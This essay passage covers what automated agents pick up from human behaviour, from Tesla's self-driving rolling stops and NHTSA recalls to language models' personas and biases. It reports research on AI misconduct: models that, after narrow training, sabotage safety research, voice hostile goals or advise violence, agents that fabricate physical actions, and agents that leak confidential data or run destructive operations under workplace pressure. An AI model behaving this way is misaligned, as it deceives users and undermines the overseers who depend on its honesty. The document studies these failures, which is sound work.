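Drivers enabled the feature by choosing a driving style. According to The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs*, both the "Average" and the "Assertive" style came with a notice that the car "may perform rolling stops". After people discussed the feature on social media, NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022. Tesla then recalled all 53,822 cars that had the software and switched the feature off with an update.

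Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" because the cars slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. Insurance Journal reported NHTSA's position that federal law prohibits selling cars with unreasonably risky defects, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". Tesla knew of no collisions related to the feature, but most of the recalled cars had used FSD for four months at most, since only a few thousand cars had it at the end of September 2021.

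Tesla recalled 362,758 cars over FSD a year later. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists four situations in which the system could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs". One concerned how long the car stayed still at a stop sign, particularly when nobody else was there. The report doesn't specify whether the cars waited too briefly, which could break the law, or too long, which could only go against custom. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall.

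### A rolling stop learned from drivers

*Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a drive with version 12 of FSD that Musk livestreamed in August 2023. The previous version contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Musk said the new one had almost none and learned to drive from videos recorded by Tesla cars, so no line of code made it stop at stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that according to Tesla's data only 0.5% of people actually stop at them. Musk said regulators had insisted that the system obey stop signs, so Tesla had trained it artificially to do so. The training evidently hadn't fully worked, since during the same drive the car slowed at a stop sign but crossed the painted line and carried on without stopping.

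The 0.5% figure is far below the 15% to 24% that roadside observers have recorded. Elluswamy mentioned it in passing, without defining a full stop, so it's hard to know how much of the gap is real. A car's sensors can register a slow crawl that a person on the pavement would count as a stop.

Regulators can deal with a programmed violation more easily than a learned one. NHTSA could read the conditions under which Tesla's 2020 software allowed a rolling stop, and Tesla could remove the behaviour by disabling one feature. A trained network has no written list of conditions, so it might also roll through a stop where the speed limit is 50 mph, or when a cyclist is approaching, if enough drivers in its training recordings did.

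Removing a learned habit means changing the training, which can go wrong. Tesla's figure implies about 5,000 full stops in a million recorded arrivals at stop signs, and engineers could keep only those. But Feest found that drivers in Berkeley stop far more often when there is cross traffic, so a network trained on the 5,000 examples might learn to stop for other cars and still roll through empty intersections. Engineers could reward full stops instead, but if the policy has a human anchor, the reward has to be large enough to overcome it.

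The two kinds of violation also seem to differ in who is to blame, because nobody at Tesla had to decide that version 12 should roll through stop signs. But a company that has measured the habit in its data also makes a decision when it releases the software.

### Has imitation caused other violations?

NHTSA has been investigating more serious violations than rolling stops since October 2025, when it opened an inquiry, PE25012, that covers about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most of the reports were of cars driving through red lights or entering lanes for oncoming traffic. By December, the agency had 62 complaints from the public, 14 crash reports from companies and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).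 It had also added violations at railway crossings to the inquiry.

The inquiry has moved slowly. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to describe its own tests and the software changes it had made, and NHTSA extended the deadline again two weeks later. On 2 September, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reported that the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and that NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

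Nobody has shown that imitation caused these violations, and NHTSA's opening document doesn't mention it. Common human habits are an unlikely explanation, because most people don't drive into oncoming lanes. Some of the Teslas stopped at a red light and then set off while it was still red, which isn't a common habit either. The cars may have misread the light or made one of the errors that cloning adds, such as relying on the wrong cue.

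NHTSA has asked Tesla what the system perceived and what it planned to do before each crash. The answers could show whether the system misread the light or made a bad decision. To trace a bad decision to imitation, engineers would also have to find similar behaviour in the training recordings, or retrain the network without those examples and see whether the problem went away.

Speeding is a better candidate for a copied habit, because so many people do it. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns petition DP26010, which alleges that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The agency counts four incidents, with no crashes, in a fleet it estimates at 1,000 cars. NHTSA has not yet opened an investigation. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the deadline for granting or denying the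 petition at around 21 January 2027. The petitioner's evidence is three videos, which can show that a car was speeding but not whether it had copied human drivers or had failed to recognise that the school zone was active.

The same problem arises with a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, where a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on, but that doesn't explain why the car failed to stop.

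### The argument for breaking the rule

Some writers think automated cars should copy certain violations deliberately. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law*, a post by an editor of the Michigan Technology Law Review, argues that cars may have to break the law to be safe and predictable. The argument can be written with four premises:

1. Other drivers expect the customary violation.
2. A car that obeys the rule surprises them.
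3. The surprise does more harm than the violation would.
4. A car should do whatever causes the least harm.

If all four are true, the car should break the rule.

Drivers expect one another to roll through a stop sign at an empty intersection, but they may not expect it of an automated car. Bin-Nun, Derler and colleagues (2022), in *How should autonomous vehicles drive?*, point out that all the cars from one company may respond to a situation the same way every time. This could make them easier to anticipate than people, whose driving styles vary. Consistency helps less with a Tesla, because it looks the same from behind whether FSD or the owner is driving.

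The evidence that lawful driving causes crashes is mixed. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Goodall in which other drivers rear-ended automated vehicles 4.8 times as often as they rear-ended human-driven ones. Goodall suspected that the way the automated vehicles stopped at intersections contributed to this. Teoh and colleagues found no such increase for Waymo's driverless cars, but they excluded minor bumps. Both findings could be right if lawful driving increases the number of minor bumps but not the number of serious crashes.

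Whether breaking a rule does more harm than following it depends on the rule. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign at 5.6 mph, and follows at that speed, will hit it at no more than 5.6 mph if it stops. That may dent a bumper or strain someone's neck. A car that rolls into the path of a cyclist can do much more harm. On a motorway, following the rule may be more dangerous than breaking it. The MTLR post describes a hypothetical car that can merge into the only safe gap by going 1 mph over the limit. If its program forbids this, it may have to brake hard in front of drivers who expect it to accelerate.

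Even then, an agent usually has other options besides surprising people or breaking the law. The merging car could have adjusted its speed earlier. A car approaching a stop sign can brake early and gently, so the driver behind has time to notice it's going to stop.

The last premise raises the question of who decides which rules an agent may break. Someone might agree that a particular violation would reduce harm and still not want a car company to choose which laws its cars obey. The MTLR post favours having lawmakers set out the exceptions in advance.

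Musk defended the rolling stop on different grounds. He claimed that rolling was harmless when nobody was near, not that full stops were dangerous. If he was right, rolling would be just as harmless if every human driver stopped fully, so his argument gives no reason to copy people. It might be a reason to change the law for cars that can see well enough.

### The argument against

Drivers who roll through stop signs have an understanding with one another, but the signs also protect people who aren't part of it. A blind pedestrian may be listening for the car to stop, and a child on a bicycle may not know that drivers treat the sign as optional. Bin-Nun and colleagues note that the written rules often give pedestrians and cyclists much more consideration than drivers do. Self-driving cars that followed the rules could give these people the priority they are already entitled to, while cars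 that copied common practice could make that practice harder to change.

Tesla's programmed feature worked only when the car detected no pedestrians or cyclists. As The Drive points out, this condition assumes that the car recognises its surroundings correctly, so it does not fully answer the objection. A full stop is most useful when the car has missed someone, because it gives the car more time to detect them and gives them more time to get out of the way.

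A second objection is that one policy can repeat a violation across a whole fleet. If each of the 53,822 recalled cars had met two empty all-way stops a day, Tesla's decision would have produced more than 100,000 rolling stops daily. Even if the cars' owners would have rolled through most of those stops themselves, their mistakes would have been more scattered than those of cars with the same software. Several of the red-light incidents in NHTSA's inquiry, for example, happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland.

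Shared software also makes mistakes easier to correct. Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem at the Joppa intersection, and it removed the rolling stop from its cars with one update. Nobody can correct all of a state's human drivers at once. A repeated mistake is therefore most dangerous before anyone discovers it, which may take a long time if it shows up only in rare situations.

Bin-Nun and colleagues expect that automated cars, once there are enough of them, will either change the local driving culture or reinforce it. If the cars roll through stops because people do, drivers will have even more reason to expect rolling. If the cars stop fully, the drivers behind them will have to slow down too, and may come to see a full stop as normal.

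The third objection is that a machine lacks a human driver's excuses. Reed and colleagues write that people often have brief lapses of attention, usually without legal consequences. Police officers miss most minor violations and let many others go with a warning. An automated car doesn't get distracted the way a person does, and it records its own speed, so it leaves evidence whenever it speeds.

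This works better for slips than for customary violations. A driver who rolls through a stop sign every morning isn't being inattentive. If the police tolerate this because the risk is small, they could tolerate it from a machine for the same reason. But the driver decides on the spot and bears the consequences, while a company decides in advance for streets its engineers have never seen.

With a supervised system such as FSD, the human driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law, even when the software rolls through a stop, so the driver may get the ticket instead of the company. A jury may still hold the company responsible for a crash. Sina reports that in August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash in which a car using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, ran a stop sign. One person died and another was seriously injured.

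### Do people hold machines to different norms?

Experiments on moral judgement suggest that people sometimes hold robots to different standards than humans. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked 316 people in two online experiments about a runaway train in a mine. The train would kill four miners unless someone diverted it toward a single miner. Some participants read about a human repairman and others about a repair robot. Participants more strongly expected the robot to divert the train, and blamed it more than the human if it did nothing.

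A later study, *AI in the Sky* (Malle and colleagues, 2019), asked participants to judge a decision about whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound when a child was nearby. Most of those who were willing to judge a machine at all thought that a human pilot, an AI and an autonomous drone should all launch it, but participants blamed the human and the machines differently. The researchers' explanation is that people are more likely to see a pilot than a machine as part of a chain of command, which can justify the pilot's actions.

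If the explanation is right, it may also apply to customs. The excuse "everyone does it" depends on belonging to a group, and people may not accept it from a car. This is a guess, because both studies were about life-and-death decisions, not small violations that most people commit.

People don't always judge machines more harshly. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about pedestrians killed by cars that a person and a machine controlled together. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. If the public reacts the same way to real crashes, a company whose supervised cars have copied a bad habit may escape some of the blame, because the human driver should have stepped in.

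### What the law expects

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, asked whether automated cars should ever speed, mount the pavement or edge through pedestrians. It received 178 responses. Reed and colleagues reviewed the published answers on speeding and mounting the pavement, and found no agreement on either.

Some respondents would never allow speeding. They worried that any tolerance would become the new limit, and argued that a car shouldn't begin a manoeuvre that requires speeding. Others would allow it briefly, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives. Some wanted cars to keep up with surrounding traffic so that frustrated drivers wouldn't overtake dangerously. None wanted cars to go much faster than the limit.

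According to the MTLR post, the Commission's paper recommended a tolerance similar to the one British police use, which is 10% of the limit plus 2 mph. A car could then drive at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, with 36% more kinetic energy than at 30 mph. Police use the tolerance to decide which drivers are worth stopping, but if engineers built it into cars, a whole fleet could end up normally driving above the limit.

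Most respondents would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, but only about a third would allow it just to keep traffic moving. British law already has a similar exception for human drivers. Driving onto a footpath is an offence, but a driver has a defence if they did it to save a life or deal with a similar emergency.

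Edging through pedestrians is the hardest of the three to justify by custom. Human drivers creep forward through a crowd and rely on people to step aside. A car that never did this might not get through, but a car designed to do it would use the threat of contact to move people, including some who can't move quickly.

Reed and colleagues conclude that neither strict obedience nor a longer list of exceptions will work, because nobody can foresee every situation. They also reject teaching cars right and wrong from examples of driving. They want public bodies to define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores possible actions by what society values, with safety first. They thought automated cars couldn't realistically be adopted on public roads without one. Waymo has since put thousands of cars on the road without any government supplying such a formula.

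The rolling stop shows how hard it would be to use such a formula. Suppose that rolling saves two seconds, and that the formula assigns $20 to an hour saved and $1 million to a serious injury avoided. The two seconds are worth about one cent, so rolling is acceptable only if it adds less than about a 1 in 90 million chance of serious injury. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would need about 270 million rolling stops without a serious injury. If the formula gave no value to time, the car would stop fully unless full stops turned out to be more dangerous.

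Bin-Nun and colleagues, who work for two companies that develop formal driving rules, describe another approach, ranking the rules by priority. Designers might rank avoiding collisions above obeying traffic law, and obeying traffic law above saving time. The car could then cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting someone, but it couldn't roll through a stop sign to save time. Waymo's cars now cross double yellow lines to get around parked delivery trucks, but a car with this ranking couldn't do that unless its designers wrote an exception.

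Bin-Nun and colleagues had two teams independently translate the same two Nevada traffic rules into formal ones, and concluded that the rules as written don't easily provide a complete description of how a car should drive. Many traffic rules rely on the driver's judgement, which programmers have to replace with numbers. But a full stop is relatively easy to specify, for example as reaching zero speed within a metre of the sign.

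Governments differ in how much rule-breaking they allow. Bin-Nun and colleagues report that Nevada, Austria and Ontario require automated cars to follow the rules of the road, while a German law recognises that human drivers occasionally need to break some of them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a middle position. It requires a self-driving car to travel safely and legally, but defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act also requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

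That benchmark is higher than the average driver's standard, but it leaves open how to decide what a careful and competent driver does. Older British law defines careless driving as falling below "what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". "Expected" can mean either "predicted" or "demanded". At an empty stop sign, people predict a rolling stop, but a driving examiner would normally fail a candidate for one. The law means "demanded", so a car can't meet the standard just by doing what most drivers do. The Act leaves the details to the safety principles, and in 2025 the government asked for evidence on how to write them.

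## What do language-model agents take over from human text?

Self-driving cars can learn from recordings of traffic, but a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from what people write. That includes textbooks and office emails, but also lies, quarrels and the thoughts of fictional characters. Companies now use these models as agents that write software, answer customers and exchange messages with other agents, so habits the models learn from text can affect what the agents do.

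### From predicting text to playing an assistant

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict how a document continues from its beginning. This is behavioural cloning with writers as the demonstrators. The text so far corresponds to the road, and the next word (or piece of a word) to the driver's action. Training maximises the same sum of log-probabilities, so the network scores higher when it gives more probability to what the writer put next, whether or not it was true.

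Writers differ widely, so a network predicts text better if it can infer who is writing. In fiction it must also track the characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A pretrained network can continue the story with David giving her a lukewarm reference, but only if it has some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, use the word "persona" for a character that a network can simulate in this way.

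A pretrained network can already serve as a crude chatbot. The developer lays out its input as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and the network fills in the Assistant's lines. Post-training then adjusts the network to make those lines more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers and the network learns to produce the kind they rate highly.

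### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, a language model still imitates characters after post-training. Post-training selects one character, the Assistant, from those the network has learned to simulate, and fills in the details. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers and support it with three kinds of evidence.

A network can learn how a character behaves from descriptions, without seeing examples of the behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of it doing so. When they told the network to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

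The second kind of evidence is behaviour that nobody had a reason to train. Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and Claude continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. Ordinary post-training is very unlikely to reward an interest in paperclips, but stories about dangerous AI often mention them.

The third comes from inside the networks, where researchers can pick out patterns of activity, called features, that correspond to traits such as sarcasm. Some of these features are active when a person in the pretraining text is being sarcastic, and artificially strengthening them makes the Assistant sarcastic too. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that networks encode emotions as clearly before post-training as after it, which also suggests that the Assistant draws on what the network learned from human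 text.

If this account is right, human psychology is a useful guide to an assistant's behaviour, because the network has to model the Assistant's personality to write its responses. The account also predicts side effects of training. For example, training an assistant to keep its instructions confidential by claiming not to know them should make it more willing to lie about other things, while training it to say that it can't share them should not.

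The Assistant may not be an ordinary human character, though. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compares the features active in the Assistant with those active in other characters. In tone and subject matter, the Assistant was most like a caring character called Jane, but the features that most directly produce Assistant-like behaviour were strongest in a character called Robot. Predicting an assistant's behaviour may therefore require knowing how fictional machines behave as well as how people do. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that the Assistant has a special position among the characters inside the network.

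### How complete is the account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how far the Assistant character explains an assistant's behaviour, and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. In between, post-training may create a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

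They illustrate the last possibility with two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trains the network to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Alice most of the time and Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would be lying, but the system as a whole would deceive the user, and studying the characters' honesty wouldn't reveal the deception.

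In one experiment, Marks and colleagues found that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They wrote a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's text. When heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same pattern held across 50 versions of the message. The pretrained network behind the model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences may have leaked into the user's lines, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles the matter.

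They also discuss mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They compare the network to an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so can't write a character who does. The comparison is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could be explained as the network writing a good character badly. Even if the account is correct, it is therefore a better guide to what an assistant will attempt than to whether it will succeed.

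Longer post-training could also make assistants less like characters from human text. Developers increased post-training substantially in 2025. Marks and colleagues didn't notice the persona selection model becoming less useful that year, but they think it could in future.

### Panic and imaginary bodies

Language-model agents can show human behaviour that doesn't suit their task. While playing Pokémon, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking, and Marks and colleagues report that its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse at those times. The expressions of panic may not have caused the bad decisions, since a difficult position in the game could have led to both. But because these expressions don't suit the task, the network was more likely predicting how a person in trouble would write than producing something that training had rewarded.

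Assistants also sometimes write as if they had bodies. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made a mistake while copying a number from the screen by hand. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". A human employee could have written either message truthfully. These false claims come from copying someone with different abilities. A robot makes the same kind of error when it imitates a person who stacks blocks faster than it can.

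### When one bad habit brings others

A network can also generalise from one kind of bad behaviour to many. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a summary in Japanese, reports that the original model rarely wrote insecure code but the retrained one did more than 80% of the time. The retrained model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers recommended violence, and others argued that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

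The persona selection model explains the result in terms of what sort of person would write such code. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the most likely sort of person can change as examples accumulate. Suppose the network starts with almost all its weight on an honest, competent Assistant, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after each piece of insecure code that nobody asked for.

| Possible character | Weight before training | Chance of writing insecure code | Weight after one example | Weight after five examples |
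|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 97% | 0.5% | 42% | Almost 0% |
| Careless | 2.9% | 20% | 51% | 3% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 80% | 7% | 97% |

A single example of flawed code mostly suggests carelessness. If five examples are all flawed, malice is by far the best explanation, because a careless programmer would have got some right. A malicious character would also give harmful advice on other subjects.

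If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters will probably write it, so the examples reveal little about which one the Assistant is. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper on the same experiments, Betley and colleagues found that giving the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as a lesson on computer security, prevented the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a similar result with a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but not if the researchers had explicitly asked it to cheat during training. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to act the part of a bully in a school play.

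*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes the effect as narrow training eroding the network's earlier safety training. Erosion alone doesn't explain well why training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the code has a harmless purpose. But the Bayesian calculation is also only an approximation. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat all post-training as this kind of update, and the retrained GPT-4o still answered most of the selected questions acceptably. According to Nature Asia (2026), it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

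By the same reasoning, copying a common violation should affect the rest of an agent's behaviour less than copying a rare one. If 85% of careful drivers and 95% of reckless ones roll through an empty stop sign, seeing someone do it raises the odds that they are reckless by only about 12%. An agent that copies this habit should therefore change little in other ways, though this prediction still needs to be tested.

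### Where do cognitive biases come from?

Language models also show many human cognitive biases. In the framing effect, for example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% mortality rate. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) built 30,000 tests for 30 such biases and ran them on 20 models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used these tests and two others to find out which stage of training the biases come from. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two collections of example instructions and answers, using three random seeds for each combination. Biases that come from the examples should be similar in models trained on the same examples, and biases that come from pretraining should be similar in models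 built from the same pretrained model.

Each test compared a model's answers to two versions of a question. One version might ask what share of a budget to allocate, while the other first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, which was positive if the model showed the bias that people usually show. Itzhak and colleagues measured how clearly these scores separated when they grouped the models in different ways. On their scale, 1 means complete separation and values near 0 mean hardly any. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by examples and 0.014 for random grouping. Versions of two other models, trained by other people, showed the same pattern.

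Pretraining therefore mattered more than the examples, although even grouping the models by pretraining gave only loose clusters. The two pretrained models differ in size and design, so the human text they were trained on may not explain the whole difference. Some of the biases weren't human. In a test of whether believing a conclusion affects judgments of a valid argument, T5 scored 0.50 after its original instruction training, but OLMo scored −0.32, the opposite of the usual human bias. Before that training, both had scored close to zero.

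Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, attribute more of the chatbots' bias to later training. They gave four chatbots and 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that people often judge harm from inaction less severely than harm from action, and that the chatbots favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

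The chatbots also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, while people did not. A chatbot with this bias might advise someone against reporting a colleague, then advise against keeping quiet if the person asks about that. Both biases appeared again in a second experiment, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third, with everyday conflicts from Reddit.

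Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the pretrained version and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Always picking the most popular human answer would exaggerate a bias that most people share, but it can't explain a preference for "no" that people don't have. Something in the chatbot training must have introduced or strengthened that preference.

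The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cheung and colleagues compared a model before and after chatbot training, and found that the biases appeared with the training. Itzhak and colleagues compared different models after training, and found that the pattern of biases depended mostly on the pretrained model. Pretraining may leave a tendency that shows up only once the model learns to answer questions. Itzhak and colleagues trained their models on example answers, not on people's ratings, so their result doesn't rule out a larger effect from RLHF. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that RLHF can pass on the raters' systematic mistakes.

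### More capable models lose some biases and keep others

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger and newer models lost some human biases but gained others. They gave models from four companies ten classic psychology questions that tested beliefs, such as how to learn from evidence, and six that tested preferences, such as how much risk to take. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the belief questions correctly, while the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. But on the preference questions, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave one human-like answer and its more advanced successor, Claude 3 Opus, gave four.

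In one preference problem, people receive $1,000 and choose between a certain extra $500 and a coin flip for an extra $1,000. In another, they receive $2,000 and choose between a certain loss of $500 and a coin flip that may lose them $1,000. Both problems offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people choose the certain amount in the first problem and gamble in the second.

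Bini and colleagues suspect that larger models do better on beliefs because they can work out the statistics, and become more human-like on preferences partly because of RLHF. They didn't test either explanation. When they told the models to think like rational investors, the answers became only modestly more rational.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do better on the standard tests. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer made the classic errors. Part of the improvement may come from having seen the questions before, since many are decades old and textbooks print the answers.

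Biases may persist longer where no answer is clearly correct. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that language models share people's tendency to blame driverless cars too readily. Developers may not always want to remove a bias, even when they can. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people often use mental shortcuts successfully, so developers have to choose which ones to keep.

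### Do agents misbehave at work the way people do?

Psychologists have studied for decades why employees leak information, sabotage equipment or do careless work. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether these psychological findings also apply to AI agents. They wrote 210 workplace tasks in which an agent could do harm by disclosing confidential information, carrying out a destructive operation or doing the job badly. They ran each task under 16 conditions, varying the messages from a boss, the messages from colleagues and the agent's stored memories of earlier work. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which is among the newest.

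The agents did something harmful in 26.7% of runs when all conditions were neutral. The table shows how much that share changed under other conditions, and what research on people would suggest.

| Change in conditions | Expected effect on misconduct | Change, in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss supportive → hostile | More | +42.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Colleagues careful → reckless | More | +39.8 | 6 of 6 |
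| Memories reassuring → resentful | More | +33.5 | 6 of 6 |
| Hostile boss, careful colleagues added | Less | −5.8 | 3 of 6 |
| Resentful memories, supportive boss and careful colleagues added | Less | +14.5 | 6 of 6 |

The first three results match what psychologists have found in people, but the match is weaker evidence of human-like psychology than it looks. The hostile boss also pressed the agent to skip checks, reveal restricted material or carry out risky operations, and the reckless colleagues encouraged similar behaviour. An agent that simply followed instructions and suggestions would have produced similar results. Isolating the effect of mistreatment would require a boss who is rude but doesn't ask for anything improper.

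In the last row, a kind boss and careful colleagues made the agents behave worse. This is harder to reconcile with human psychology, because they ought to calm a resentful employee, or at worst have no effect. Agents also improperly disclosed information less often with all three bad influences (50.3% of runs) than with two (60.1%), which was unexpected. The rate with none was 16.5%. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third bad influence may add little pressure and some confusion, but they haven't tested this. A manager who relied on experience with people would have correctly predicted the effect of each bad influence, but could still have been wrong about the combinations.

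### What people expect after seeing one answer

People who use a language model have to guess which tasks it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. The revisions followed a pattern, and a small network trained on them could predict fairly well when someone would revise their estimate.

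The models often didn't fit the pattern. Llama 2, another Meta model, correctly worked out which position one football player ended up in. This made people more confident that it could do the same for a teammate, but it got that almost identical question wrong. It also answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy correctly but couldn't tell which of two short stories described something clearly morally wrong. If a person made those mistakes in an exam, the examiner would be suspicious of their correct answers.

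Such gaps can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers. But a user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided among them, a third of its answers will be wrong.

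To compare eight real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's expectations with

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is the chance of success that people would give the model on a question, according to the trained network, and y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The number α sets how much more a wrong answer costs than a right one gains. It pays to use the model only when b is greater than α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that perfect expectations would score 1.

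When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. For both models, people would have given those answers slightly more than a 60% chance of being right. The difference between the two models was small, but GPT-4's greater ability did not make its mistakes easier to foresee.

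All eight models are now old, and people saw only one answer before guessing. Regular users may learn where a model fails, as people learn to anticipate a robot's movements, but each new version may fail in different places.

### Safeguards built for human mistakes

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) explains why unfamiliar errors are hard to catch. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge or when they are tired, and they often know when a task is beyond them. Society has built safeguards around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments before closing a wound. A language model doesn't get tired, can fail on an easy question after answering a hard one, and may sound equally confident both times.

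Suppose an office checks only the hardest tenth of its work. If employees make 100 mistakes and 80 of them are in that tenth, the checks catch 80 and miss 20. If an AI agent makes only 20 mistakes but they are spread evenly across the work, the checks catch two and miss 18, so almost as many errors get through even though the agent makes a fifth as many.

Some failures resemble human ones. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, while concentrating on a narrow task, leave out safety warnings they would otherwise report. A second reader with no particular task, a common safeguard against human inattention, might help here too. Schneier and Sanders also note that people's answers to surveys depend on how the questions are worded, as language models' answers do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces some errors to human biases that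 models copy, and others to models' lack of basic abilities that people have.

A system that makes both kinds of error may mislead people more if it sounds human. A fluent, apologetic tone encourages users to judge an assistant as they would a colleague, and its human-like mistakes make this seem reasonable. They may then check its work where a colleague would struggle and miss errors elsewhere. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Schneier and Sanders tested whether a human tone has this effect. Researchers could test this by presenting the same answers in conversational and mechanical styles and comparing which answers people check.

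Schneier and Sanders suggest two ways to reduce the problem. Developers could penalise strange mistakes more heavily during training, so that the remaining mistakes are more like people's. Or users could adopt checks that suit machines, such as asking the same question many times in different words, which would annoy a human colleague. Rephrasing would expose a chatbot that answers "no" to both versions of a dilemma, but not one that recommends doing nothing however the user asks, because its answers would all agree.

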